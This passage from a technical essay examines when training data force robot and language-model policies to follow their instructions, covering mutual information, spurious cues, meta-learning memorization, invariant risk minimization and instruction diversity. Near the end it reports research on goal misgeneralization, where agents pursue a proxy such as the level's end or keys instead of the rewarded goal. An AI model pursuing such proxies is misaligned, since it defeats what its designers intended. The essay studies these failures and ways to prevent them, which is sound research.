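where Y is the disease, E the brand and X the image. This quantity is the conditional mutual information: how much the brand tells us about the disease once we have seen the image. If the edge of the image gives the brand away, the quantity is zero and naming the brand adds nothing. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, arrive at the same inequality for models that see other inputs from the same environment as context. With enough context, such a model approaches the best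 rule for each environment, and it beats pooled training if the inequality holds.

For an instructed robot, the instruction takes the place of the brand and the right action takes the place of the disease. The inequality then becomes the first of five conditions on the training data:

1. The same scene occurs with different instructions that demand different actions, so that I(A; L | X) > 0.
2. Every rule that ignores the instruction makes mistakes in some training episodes.
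3. Cues vary independently of the instruction.
4. Each instruction occurs in varied scenes, so that it cannot stand for one memorised movement.
5. The training instructions cover the words and combinations that people will use later well enough that the agent has not merely memorised a list of sentences.

### Conflicting requests in one scene

If the demonstrator always obeys, the scene and the instruction together determine the action, and so

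I(A; L | X) = H(A | X) ≤ H(L | X).

H(A | X) is the uncertainty about the action that remains after seeing the scene, and H(L | X) is the remaining uncertainty about the instruction. *LangForce* uses the upper bound to explain why robots trained on one task per scene ignore language. If the scene predicts the instruction, the instruction adds no information about the action beyond what the scene provides.

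A policy can ignore even an unpredictable instruction if all the possible instructions in a scene require the same action. If people in a kitchen say "bring the cup" or "fetch the cup" at random, nobody can guess the sentence from the scene, but both sentences require the same action, so I(A; L | X) is still zero. Such paraphrases may still help the robot understand more people.

Tasks share "the same scene" if the robot can't learn visual features that predict the request in new episodes. The images don't have to match pixel for pixel, because no two camera images do, so each image in a finite dataset comes with only one instruction. One way to test whether such features exist is to train a model to guess the task from the first image. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, with a policy that received no instructions.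 On ten tasks that share a scene, it identified the task 8.6% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing. On a benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks, it identified the task more than 99.9% of the time, and removing the language raised the robot's success rate by about 2.7 points.

The tasks also have to conflict at the point in the episode where the policy needs the instruction. Once a demonstrator's arm is above the cup, the image shows which object the demonstrator is fetching, and the instruction adds no information for the rest of the episode. Such recordings give a robot little training in responding when a person changes their mind halfway. *ReSteer* (2026) estimates I(A; L | S) for the states S that a robot passes through and concentrates new training data on the states where it is low. However, a trained policy with a high value may still not follow instructions, because different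 prompts may lead to different wrong actions.

### What a robot loses by ignoring the words

In one kitchen, people usually ask for the cup, but in a fraction ε of episodes they ask for the bowl instead, where ε is at most one half. The scene gives no hint of which request is coming. A robot that ignores language and fetches the cup with probability p makes a mistake with probability

pε + (1 − p)(1 − ε).

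This is lowest at p = 1, where it equals ε. The table compares this error with the information that the instruction carries.

| Swapped requests (ε) | Lowest error without language | I(A; L \| X) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 bits |
| 1% | 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 10% | 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 25% | 25% | 0.81 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 1 bit |

If the kitchen has only one request, a robot that ignores the instruction makes no mistakes for training to correct. With two equally common requests for different objects, it is wrong half the time whatever it does. With n such requests, it is wrong in 1 − 1/n of episodes, so with ten it should succeed 10% of the time. Experimental results are very close to this. On the ten tasks with a shared scene, Chen and colleagues measured 9.2% success without language and 95.8% with it, and *LangForce* reports 9.8% and 97.4%.

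How the swapped requests are spread across kitchens matters, even though the number of kitchens does not appear in the formula. If one kitchen in a hundred has an even split and the others have one request each, a policy that ignores language has an average error of only 0.5%. Worse, a policy can fit the data perfectly by following the words in that one kitchen and going by the tiles everywhere else. A network might still learn to follow the words in general, perhaps because that rule is simpler, but the data don't require it.

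With unlimited data, a rule that ignores the instruction does worse than one that follows it whenever ε is above zero, but with limited data the size of ε matters a great deal. If ε is 1%, about a hundred of ten thousand episodes contradict the rule that ignores the instruction, and a large network may be able to memorise those by some accidental detail of each image.

So far, whenever requests have conflicted, training has also penalised mistakes, but it doesn't always. Suppose a robot learns by trial and error, and an episode counts as a success if the requested object arrives eventually. A robot that ignores the words can bring the cup, then the bowl, and succeed whether it was asked for the cup or the bowl. Ignoring the request doesn't lower its reward unless the designers penalise wrong deliveries or delay.

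Sloppy demonstrators can have a similar effect. If they fetch the cup 90% of the time when asked for it and 60% of the time when asked for the bowl, the instruction carries information about which object they will fetch. But "always fetch the cup" matches their choices as often as any rule that uses the instruction. A training method that scores the probabilities the robot assigns to each action would still reward it for using the instruction, but one that only counts matches would not.

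The simplest way to check whether a dataset forces a policy to use its instruction is to train two copies of a model, one with the instruction and one without, and compare their errors. Müller and colleagues use such comparisons to test their criteria. They caution that a weak model or too little data can hide a real benefit, and that a poorly chosen model can show a benefit that doesn't exist.

### Cues that come with the request

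An even split of requests does not force a policy to use its instruction if something in the scene, such as the evaluator's camera, perfectly predicts the request. The instruction then adds no information about the correct action beyond what the scene already provides (I(A; L | X) = 0), so a robot can ignore language and never make a mistake.

An imperfect cue also partly removes the pressure to use the instruction. If a lamp lights the requested object 90% of the time, a robot that goes to the lit object is wrong in 10% of episodes. The pressure to use the words is then the same as if the collectors had swapped only 10% of the requests, even though the two requests are equally likely given everything else in the kitchen. If the lamp lights an object at random, the robot is wrong half the time again.

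Strictly speaking, independence is more than the data need for the instruction to be identifiable. If the demonstrations are perfect and unlimited, it is enough that every combination of cue and instruction turns up sometimes, since each mismatch counts against the cue. Independence is still the better target for anyone collecting data, because it removes the partial success that a robot can get from the cue. (If a cue's reliability differs between known environments, methods such as invariant risk minimization can use that difference as well.)

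The cues also need to be checked in combination, not just one at a time. For example, a lamp and a radio might each be on in half of the episodes, whatever the request, while people ask for the cup exactly when only one of them is on. The two devices together would then perfectly predict the request, even though neither is correlated with it on its own.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes an example from outside robotics, a language-model agent trained by reinforcement learning to answer factual questions with a web search and mathematical questions with a Python interpreter. In training, the factual questions came with a particular formatting cue. When the researchers added the same cue to a mathematical question, the agent called the search tool, although the question required code. The two tasks required different actions, but the cue always came with the same action, so the agent lost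 no reward in training by choosing the tool based on the formatting.

### One instruction in many scenes

A robot can also fail by ignoring the scene. If the cup is always on the left and the bowl on the right during training, the robot may learn to reach left whenever it is told to "bring the cup". *Seeing Is Not Reaching* describes this instruction shortcut, which causes no mistakes in training but would make the robot fail as soon as someone moved the cup.

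The kitchen calculation also applies here, with the roles of the scene and the request reversed. If the cup is on the left in all but a fraction δ of episodes, a robot that hears the request but cannot see the table can assume the cup is on the left and be wrong with probability δ. The training data should therefore make rules that use only the scene or only the words fail often. Ten requests in a single fixed layout make only the scene-based rule fail, because the robot could store one movement for each request.

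Large robot datasets tend to have little variety within each sub-dataset and large differences between sub-datasets. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes shortcuts to these two properties, which can cause a task to appear mostly with its own scenery.

### Sentences the robot has not heard

Even if a dataset meets all these requirements for 50 sentences, the robot could still store them as a list of 50 entries, each linked to a routine that reliably finds one object wherever it stands. In every training episode, it would behave exactly like a robot that understood the sentences. We can't tell the two apart from training error, so we have to judge how well the instructions cover the sentences that people will use later.

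Training on some combinations of words does not force a policy to interpret each word separately. Ten colours and ten kinds of object make 100 requests of the form "bring the red bowl". If training includes 30 of these and covers every colour and every object, a rule that interprets the two words separately fits the data, but so does a list that matches each of the 30 sentences to its task. Which of them the network learns depends on its design and on what it learned earlier from text. Training on more combinations makes the list longer and the word-by-word rule simpler by comparison. This should help if networks tend to learn simpler rules, but both would still fit the data.

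Gupta and colleagues explain that a description can help with a new environment because it resembles other descriptions, whereas an arbitrary index such as "environment 17" carries no information about environment 18. A language model that has learned how to respond to "You are talking to a teenager" has a good chance of responding well to "You are now speaking to a teenager", even if it has never seen that sentence. An instruction loses this advantage if it works only as a label for a known task.

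### The memorization problem in meta-learning

The closest formal precedent for these conditions comes from meta-learning, which trains a system on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. Each task has a small training set D and some test inputs x\*, and the system should use D to work out what the task is. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) showed that systems often fail to use D this way.

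They call a set of tasks mutually exclusive if no single model can solve all of them without looking at D. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (Rajendran, Irpan and Jang, 2020) illustrates this with two tasks. In one, the answer is 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat, and in the other it is the reverse, so a picture of a dog does not determine the answer. Two conflicting requests in the same kitchen are also mutually exclusive, but kitchens with one request each are not, because a single rule that ignores the request can handle them all.

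If the tasks are not mutually exclusive, the system can simply learn all of them and ignore the examples. Yin and colleagues define complete memorization as

I(ŷ\*; D | x\*, θ) = 0,

where ŷ\* is the system's prediction and θ its learned weights. With the instruction in place of D and the scene in place of x\*, this describes a policy that ignores its instruction. Memorization is harmful when the correct answer for a new task does depend on D.

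Their main example is pose prediction. The system gets greyscale pictures of an object and must predict how far the object is rotated from a reference position. Each object has its own reference position, which the system can learn only from the examples in D. But there were just 50 objects in training, so a network could memorise the reference position of each one, recognise the object in the picture and ignore the examples. It would then have no way to determine the reference position of a new object.

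Random variation in training influenced whether a network memorised the objects or used the examples. The networks that memorised had lower training error, so choosing the network with the lowest training error would have meant choosing one that had memorised the objects.

The remedy that Yin and colleagues propose is to limit the information that the weights can hold. Training learns a probability distribution q(θ) over the weights instead of fixed values, and adds a penalty to the prediction error:

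β · D_KL(q(θ) ‖ N(0, I)).

The penalty measures how far the distribution has moved from standard random noise, and β sets the penalty's strength. It applies only to the weights that aren't used to adapt to the examples. Storing 50 reference positions in those weights therefore adds much more to the penalty than reading the position off the examples does.

They tested this on two meta-learning methods. MAML learns starting weights that a few training steps can adapt to a new task, and conditional neural processes (CNP) condense the examples into a summary that a second network uses. On 15 new objects, the penalty reduced MAML's mean squared error from 5.39 to 2.26 and CNP's from 8.48 to 2.89. Weight decay, a standard way of keeping weights small, reduced CNP's error only to 6.86.

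The comparison somewhat overstates the penalty's benefit. Rajendran and colleagues found that the original MAML baseline already used weight decay, which hurt its performance, and that removing the weight decay reduced the error from 5.39 to 3.74. Most of the improvement over MAML's published score therefore requires no special treatment of memorization, though the remaining improvement is still substantial.

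The penalty made the largest difference in a test on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The system had to sort new characters into 20 classes after seeing one example of each class. Yin and colleagues gave each character the same class number throughout training, so the tasks were not mutually exclusive. MAML scored 7.8%, barely above the 5% expected from guessing, and the penalty raised this to 83.3%. On photographs with five classes, the penalty raised the score from 26.3% to 43.6%, only slightly above the 41.1% achieved by picking the class of the most similar example.

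### Creating conflict by changing the labels

The alternative is to change the data so that memorization no longer works. Rajendran and colleagues do this by randomising the labels. In each task, a random key K determines which class gets which number, and the same key applies to the examples and the test inputs. A picture alone no longer determines the answer, because the system has to recover the key from the examples. If each combination of key, input and label leads to a different combination of input and new label, then

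H(Y′ | X) = H(Y | X) + H(K),

where Y′ is the new label. All the randomness in the key turns into uncertainty that only the examples can remove.

Their experiments separate the effect of conflict from the effect of variety. They used Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and trained MAML to tell five classes apart after one example of each. With fixed groups of classes and fixed labels, accuracy was 30.2%. Shuffling the labels within the same groups raised it to 42.7%. Also forming new groups, so that each class appeared alongside many others, raised it to 46.0%. Shuffling the labels, which made the existing tasks conflict, therefore accounted for 12.5 of the 15.8 points gained.

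The pattern was similar on a small set of pictures of objects in a robot's grip, where accuracy rose from 72.5% to 79.8% and then to 83.1%. Two methods that classify by similarity to the examples already have to use those examples, so shuffling the labels had no effect on them and only the new groups helped.

Conflict isn't always necessary in practice. On Omniglot with five classes, MAML reached 98.1% even when the tasks were not mutually exclusive. Rajendran and colleagues conclude that a system with enough training data can learn the general solution even where memorization is possible. So when a language-blind rule fits the data perfectly, as in the kitchens with one request, a policy could learn that rule but won't necessarily do so.

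Conflict is not sufficient either. Rajendran and colleagues describe a second failure, learner overfitting, in which the system uses the examples but can do so only for the tasks it trained on. This corresponds to the robot with a list of 50 sentences.

### How far the analogy goes

Rajendran and colleagues describe memorization in terms that cover instructions. They treat a meta-learner as a function of two inputs and say that it memorizes when it relies too heavily on the input that happens to be sufficient in training. Yin and colleagues also suspect that the problem extends to other kinds of prediction in which one input specifies the task.

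Instructions differ from examples in three important ways, however. First, examples can define a new task from scratch, whereas an instruction is useful only to an agent that knows what the words mean. A meta-learner that uses its examples properly can handle an object that nobody has named, but a robot can use its instructions properly and still fail when it hears a new word. The robot therefore depends more on the coverage of its training instructions.

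Instructed robots also need a different remedy from meta-learning. Shuffling labels works in meta-learning because each task comes with examples that show what the labels mean. An instructed robot has no such examples, so if "cup" sometimes meant the cup and sometimes the bowl, the robot would learn to ignore the word. Designers can instead randomise which request a person makes in a given scene. If they choose with equal probability among n requests that demand different actions, the scene alone leaves log₂ n bits of uncertainty about the action, and the request removes all of it.

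Labels can't always be assigned at random. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that prescribes medicines, where nobody could randomly match prescriptions to symptoms. For such cases, Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021), in *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, change the training objective instead of the labels, so that the system's internal summaries of different tasks stay far apart. In robotics, some scenes permit only one sensible request. For example, a robot facing a single closed drawer can't learn much from being asked to close it.

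The third difference is that the penalty on stored information may not carry over to instructions. It works because memorising many tasks takes more information than inferring them from the examples. But learning which room goes with which task doesn't clearly take more information than learning which sentence goes with which task, since either could be a short list. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues with sine curves of different heights, MAML and CNP learned new curves from examples until the researchers added an input that identified the height of each training curve. Both methods then memorised a curve for each label and did badly on new ones. With the penalty, CNP's error fell from about 0.9 to about 0.1. The penalty was meant to discourage use of the input that identified the task, which was the shortcut in that experiment. An instruction also identifies the task, but the system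 is supposed to use it.

### Can more tasks create spurious correlations?

*Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (2022) argues that extra tasks can do harm, whereas in the cases above they at worst had no effect. It studies multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks together and shares what it learns between them. Such a network may rely on knowledge that correlates with a task's labels but has no causal connection to them, and then fail when the correlation changes.

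Suppose, for example, that a network looks at photographs of kitchens and answers whether there is a cup and whether there is a bowl. Each is present in half the photographs, and the two answers agree in 90% of them. The network has one feature that detects cups correctly 80% of the time and another that does the same for bowls, and their errors are independent. When the cup feature indicates no cup, the chance that there is one is 20%. If the bowl feature also indicates a bowl, the chance rises to 42%. The best predictor of cups therefore uses the evidence for bowls, which will mislead it in a kitchen where people own only one of the two.

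If the two answers agree only half the time, the bowl feature carries no information about cups, and the best estimate stays at 20%. The 2022 paper proves more generally that, with unlimited data, a task's reliance on the other task's feature vanishes when the labels agree exactly half the time. A network trained only on cups could in principle use bowls too, but it would have to learn to detect them on its own, whereas training on both tasks together already provides a good bowl detector.

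In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlation in Multi-Task Learning*, Chai and colleagues (2025) also blame this sharing of knowledge. They look for correlated tasks by resampling the data class by class and checking how the labels of the other tasks change. They then fine-tune each task's predictor to ignore information about the tasks it is spuriously correlated with, and report better generalization on six datasets.

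The objection also applies to instructed robots, although they carry out one task at a time. Suppose the cup and the bowl are always on opposite sides of the table. Each object appears on both sides equally often, so the robot cannot learn a single movement for each object. People also request both objects equally often in every layout, so it has to use the words. But it can still find a cup that is partly hidden behind a jug by locating the bowl, which requests for the bowl have taught it to do well, and reaching for the opposite side. If the bowl is missing or next to the cup, the robot may reach for the wrong place even though it has understood the request.

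In this case the positions of two objects are correlated, and the remedy is to place them independently. Asking the robot for more objects does not help and may make the problem worse. Two objects form one pair whose positions could be correlated, but 50 objects form 1,225 pairs, and each new request gives the robot a reason to learn to recognise another object that might serve as a cue to where the others are.

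## Is varied data enough, or must training look for invariance?

Training can discourage a robot from following a cue in two ways. Pooled training penalises following the cue when that leads to a mistake. An invariance objective, such as IRM's, also penalises following a cue that is more reliable in one environment than another. Which one a designer needs depends on the cue and on how well the instruction predicts the action that training counts as correct.

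The table shows the six possible cases. It assumes unlimited data, enough labelled environments, and a learner that always finds the best rule for its objective.

| Does the instruction settle the action? | Varying cue | Fixed but imperfect cue | Perfect fixed cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, always | Pooled training suffices | Pooled training suffices | Neither helps: the cue and the instruction tie |
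| No, and the cue helps to predict the exceptions | Needs an invariance objective | Neither helps: both objectives use the cue | Neither helps: the cue beats the instruction |

The upper row covers robots that copy a demonstrator who always does as asked, and robots that learn by trial and error from a correct reward. The lower row covers the demonstrator who fetched the wrong object in a fifth of episodes, while a lamp tended to light whichever object the demonstrator chose. In the right-hand column, something other than the training data has to make the robot follow the instruction.

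### When mistakes alone rule out a cue

Suppose the demonstrator always fetches the requested object, and the lamp lights that object in 95% of episodes in room A and 75% in room B. With equal numbers of episodes from each room, a robot that follows the lamp is wrong 15% of the time, while a robot that follows the words is never wrong. Pooled training therefore favours the words, even though it ignores which room each episode came from. It would do the same if the lamp were right 85% of the time in both rooms, although comparing the rooms would then show no difference in the lamp's accuracy.

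The same holds for any cue that sometimes conflicts with the instruction. A rule that makes no mistakes in training can deviate from the instruction only on combinations of request, scene and cue that are absent from the training data.

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, draw the distinction behind the two rows. Let Φ\* pick out the invariant features of an input X, and let Y be the target. The invariant features are fully informative if, in every environment,

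Y ⊥ X | Φ\*(X).

Invariant features are fully informative if, once we know them, nothing else in the input helps to predict the target. If something else helps in at least one environment, they are only partially informative.

Random mistakes by the demonstrator don't necessarily make an instruction partially informative. A cue lowers the average error only if it carries information about those mistakes. Suppose the demonstrator obeys 80% of requests, but the assistant with the lamp follows the request and ignores the demonstrator. When the lamp and the words conflict, the words are still right 80% of the time, so using the lamp wouldn't lower the average error in pooled training.

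The robot can also make those mistakes itself. Suppose the demonstrator is perfect, but the robot's speech recogniser confuses "cup" and "bowl" in 10% of episodes. If the lamp lights the requested object 95% of the time, independently of the recogniser's errors, then the lamp is right in 68% of the episodes where it conflicts with what the robot heard. Pooled training would therefore make the robot follow the lamp. Better speech recognition would solve this problem as well as an invariance objective would.

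### How an invariance objective can fail

Suitable data do not guarantee that an invariance objective works, even where one is needed. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a model in which the label y is +1 or −1 and each environment e generates two groups of features:

z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c²I) and z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e²I).

The features in z_c are invariant because their mean μ_c and variance σ_c² are the same in every environment. The d_e features in z_e also predict the label, but their mean and variance depend on the environment. Both groups are noisy, so the invariant features give only partial information about the label.

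For linear models, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more than d_e environments, barring coincidences. With d_e environments or fewer, and linearly independent means, a predictor that uses the environmental features can satisfy all of IRM's constraints and have lower training error than the invariant predictor, so IRM returns the wrong one. The lamp and the buzzer whose combined strength was the same in two rooms are an example, with two cues and only two environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that, when the environmental features are informative enough, a predictor that uses no invariant features can satisfy the constraints and have lower training error than the invariant one.

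For nonlinear models, they construct a predictor that ignores the environmental features for inputs close to the training data and uses them for inputs further away. A robot of this kind would obey the words in surroundings like those it trained in and let the lamp influence it elsewhere. On the training data, the constructed predictor differs from the invariant one in at most a fraction

p = exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8)

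of examples, where ε is a number above 1 that sets how far "close" extends. With 100 environmental features and ε = 2, that is about four examples in a million. IRM's penalty for the difference shrinks in proportion to p², so it is negligible.

In a new environment far enough from the training ones, this predictor behaves on nearly every input like one trained on the pooled data. If the correlation between the environmental features and the label is reversed there, the predictor can be wrong about 97% of the time. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that training would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that IRM therefore offers no real improvement for nonlinear models, because pooled training should do about as well if the training environments cover everything the model will be used on, and IRM has no guarantee either if they don't.

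*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) describes a different failure, which more environments may not fix. Its example has two binary inputs, which can stand for the words and the lamp. The demonstrator obeys 90% of requests, and the lamp matches the demonstrated action 80% of the time in room A and 75% in room B. A rule outputs a number, where +1 means certainty that the demonstrator will fetch the cup and −1 means certainty that they will fetch the bowl. Its loss is half the squared error. The table shows the outputs when someone asks for the cup. It also shows the losses in both rooms and in a new room where the lamp matches the action only 10% of the time.

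| Method | Output, lamp on cup | Output, lamp on bowl | Loss in room A | Loss in room B | Loss in new room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, exact constraints | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, practical constraints | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

All three rules choose the requested object every time, so they differ only in confidence. But the practical version of IRM depends on the lamp more than pooled training does, and it has the highest loss in the new room.

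The reason is that the practical version tests only whether multiplying all the outputs by the same number would reduce the error. In room A, the best outputs are 0.95 when the lamp agrees with the words and 0.38 when it doesn't. The practical rule is slightly overconfident in the first case and underconfident in the second, and these errors cancel in the test, as they do in room B. The test's condition is linear in the lamp's reliability, so a rule that passes in two rooms passes in every room of this kind. Kamath and colleagues show that IRM selects the same rule however many rooms they add, provided the lamp is right more than 72% of the time in each.

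Chance variation is also a problem, because two samples hardly ever show exactly the same correlation. In another example, with three environments, the practical constraints led to the right rule. But when Kamath and colleagues shifted the reliabilities by at most half a percentage point, about what a finite sample might produce, the only rule they found that met the constraints output zero for every input. A softer penalty tolerates small differences, but someone has to choose its strength.

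### Invariance objectives against pooled training

In the best-known comparison, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) trained 45,900 networks to compare pooled training with eight alternatives on DomainBed, their suite of seven image datasets. Each dataset came from several sources, and they held one source out for testing. When they tuned every method on data from the training sources, pooled training averaged 67.0% accuracy, IRM 66.0% and the best alternative 67.2%. No method beat pooled training's average by more than one point, however they tuned the methods.

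This result is weaker evidence about noisy instructions than it might seem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in six of the datasets, the source changes what the images look like but probably not how an image relates to its label. For example, a photograph and a cartoon of a dog are both labeled "dog". If the object determines the label, one would expect pooled training to be enough.

The exception was the coloured digits, where colour predicts some of the errors in the labels. When the researchers tuned both methods on the training sources, IRM scored 51.8% and pooled training 52.0%. When they tuned on the test source, IRM scored 70.2% and pooled training 58.5%. IRM's advantage therefore depended on choosing its settings with data in which colour was misleading, and a designer who has such data could simply train on it.

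Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) found more favourable evidence when they tested IRM on text in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They used a small language model, DistilBERT, to turn each text into 768 numbers, and trained only a linear classifier on those numbers. They created shortcuts by inserting words that depended on the label, by giving the label and the inserted words a common cause, or by selecting examples in which a feature matched the label. The shortcut's correlation with the label differed in strength between two training environments and reversed in the test.

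IRM scored 7 to 58 percentage points higher than pooled training in the reversed test, across all three datasets and all three kinds of shortcut. For example, in one test the classifier predicted whether a book review was helpful, and an inserted word matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. After the reversal, pooled training scored 11.7% and IRM 67.2%. But IRM did 2 to 12 points worse on data where the shortcut still worked.

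Grunenwald and colleagues then mislabeled more of the training data without changing the shortcut's strength. Pooled training relied increasingly on the shortcut and did worse after the reversal, while IRM's accuracy changed little. The distinction between full and partial information predicts this result.

A test on real biographies shows a similar effect that doesn't come only from wrong labels. Grunenwald and colleagues trained classifiers to tell two professions apart, using one environment where the person's gender matched the profession's stereotype 99% of the time and another where it matched 80% of the time. When the match was reversed, IRM averaged 79% over ten pairs of professions and pooled training averaged 43%. IRM's advantage was 44 points for professions with similar descriptions, such as physician and nurse, and 27 points for very different ones, such as rapper and nurse.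 Wrong labels can't explain this difference, since a quarter of the labels were wrong for every pair. IRM's advantage probably varied because gender is more useful to a classifier when the rest of the text makes the professions hard to separate.

IRM's results were weaker when the shortcut itself carried meaning. The researchers inserted actors' names into film reviews, so that one name usually accompanied praise and another criticism. With pooled training, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 18.6 points compared with the unaltered reviews. A strong IRM penalty reduced this drop to 4.9 points, although opposite effects on the two classes partly cancelled out in that figure. The strong penalty also lowered overall test accuracy from 73.9% to 70.4%. A penalty one-tenth as strong raised overall accuracy slightly, to 74.5%, but a misleading name still lowered accuracy by 14.6 points.

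These experiments suit IRM well. They use a linear classifier, two environments and one deliberately created shortcut, which is close to the easy case in Rosenfeld and colleagues' analysis. Keeping the language model fixed also rules out the flexible solutions that worried Rosenfeld and colleagues. The researchers knew the shortcut in advance and built the environments around it. Earlier work that they cite found little benefit when the environments were just different genres of text. IRM is therefore most promising when someone can find or build environments in which a cue's reliability differs, but cannot remove the cue or make it random.

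### What ordinary training learns from varied data

If the reward is correct and a cue sometimes disagrees with the goal, ordinary training should be enough in principle. The video game CoinRun shows how few disagreements can make a difference in practice. The player starts at the left of a level and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

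The 100,000 levels had different obstacles, but the coin was at the right-hand end in all of them, so their variety could not teach the agent to seek the coin rather than the end. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, or about 2,000, the agent went for it far more often in the test. In those levels, running to the end could miss the reward. Moving the coin in a larger share of levels helped further.

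Even the original agent responded to the coin a little, since it missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. But it mainly ran right. When Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall at the end of the level, it kept going in all 114 trials.

Frequent but small changes worked less well in a maze game where the agent had to reach a piece of cheese. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a square region in the upper right corner and varied the region's size. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, although the exact corner had stopped being a perfect cue well before that. One possible explanation is that going to the corner still brought the agent close to the cheese, so the mistake did little harm. The two games also differ in other ways, so the size and frequency of the changes may not explain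 the different results.

Their third example involves keys and chests rather than location. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened in a maze, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. It had learned to value the keys themselves, which it came across more often than the reward. More mazes with the same ratio would have preserved the correlation between keys and reward, whereas in training mazes with spare keys, the detours would have lowered the agent's return.

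A follow-up from 2025 explains why rare disagreements might not always be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* considers training that stops once the agent's average reward is within ε of the best possible, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of training levels that distinguish the true goal from the proxy. If

α ≤ ε,

then an agent that pursues the proxy in every level can already be good enough for training to stop. With disagreements in 1% of levels and a tolerance of 2%, for instance, nothing in the average score forces the agent to change. The CoinRun result is compatible with this because the theorem says only that the proxy may survive.

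The remedy in the same paper is to change which levels the agent trains on. An agent's regret in a level is the difference between the best possible reward there and the reward it earns. A second program searches for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. If the agent runs past coins, the levels with misplaced coins have high regret, so they become common in training without anyone identifying the proxy. An agent within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best reward on any mix of the available levels.

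In experiments with small grid worlds, agents trained on a fixed mix of levels misgeneralized, while regret-based training was more robust but sometimes failed too. Regret-based training also requires that the designer can create levels where the goal and the proxy conflict, and has a reward that is correct in those levels, which may not be the case.

Variety in the instructions can matter in a similar way. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, trained small language models to follow instructions of the form "replace this string of letters with that one". They kept the training set at a million examples, varied the number of distinct instructions and tested the models on unseen instructions. Models trained on fewer than 300 instructions never generalised, even with thousands of examples of each, while models trained on 1,000 or more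 always did. Most of the change happened at around 400.

These models could have memorised a routine for each instruction, like the robot that stores 50 sentences as a list. The sharp change suggests that the general rule becomes easier to learn than such a list once the number of instructions reaches the hundreds. The figure of 400 comes from this task and these models, and there is no reason to expect the same threshold for a robot.

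The kind of instruction mattered as well as the number. Zhang and colleagues trained some models only on strings with a particular pattern, such as repeated letters, and these models scored zero on less regular strings. Models trained on a mixture of three patterns could handle strings that fitted none of them, given enough instructions.

Varying the text that the instruction applied to also reduced the number of instructions a model needed. The researchers tested models on texts in which the string to replace occurred between one and 20 times. With 500 instructions, models trained on texts with a single number of occurrences scored at most 7%, while a model trained on five different numbers scored 62%. With 200 instructions, every model scored zero, so varying the text did not make up for having too few instructions.

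When a few instructions supplied most of the examples, models trained on 1,000 instructions did much worse, but models trained on 10,000 or more did only slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues also tested Llama-2, a language model already trained on ordinary text, on the harder task of replacing a word and encrypting the replacement. With few instructions, it succeeded only where no replacement was necessary, and it improved as the number of instructions grew. None of these experiments included a cue that competed with the instruction, so they show when a model learns to follow new instructions, but not when it stops relying on a competing cue.

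### Why an easy cue can outlast the evidence against it

Models trained in the ordinary way sometimes keep using a cue even when the data contradict it and the right feature predicts the label perfectly. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found this failure even after ruling out one common explanation, that the cue is simpler to learn. In one experiment, a linear classifier had to tell low digits from high ones, which it could do perfectly from the digit's features. A separate input, imitating a background colour, matched the label only some of the time. The more often it matched in training, the worse the classifier did when the researchers reversed the correlation.

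Nagarajan and colleagues trace this to two effects of an uneven dataset, one geometric and one statistical. The geometric effect arises because a classifier that uses the background for the many examples where that works needs the digits' shapes mainly for the few exceptions. Separating a few exceptions by shape takes smaller weights than separating the whole dataset that way, and standard training tends towards solutions with small weights.

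The statistical effect comes from the speed of learning, and the lamp gives a simple example. Write s = +1 for a request for the cup and −1 for the bowl, and let ℓ be +1 or −1 according to which object the lamp lights. The demonstrator always obeys, and the lamp lights the requested object 90% of the time. The robot computes

score = w_s·s + w_ℓ·ℓ

and fetches the cup if the score is positive. Suppose both weights start at zero and training follows the gradient of an exponential loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. The lamp is usually right, so its weight grows at first, until the rare conflicts balance the many agreements. This happens at

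w_ℓ = ½ ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.1.

The weight on the words grows only logarithmically with training time. The lamp's weight is about 17% of the weight on the words after 1,000 units of time, and still about 8% after a million.

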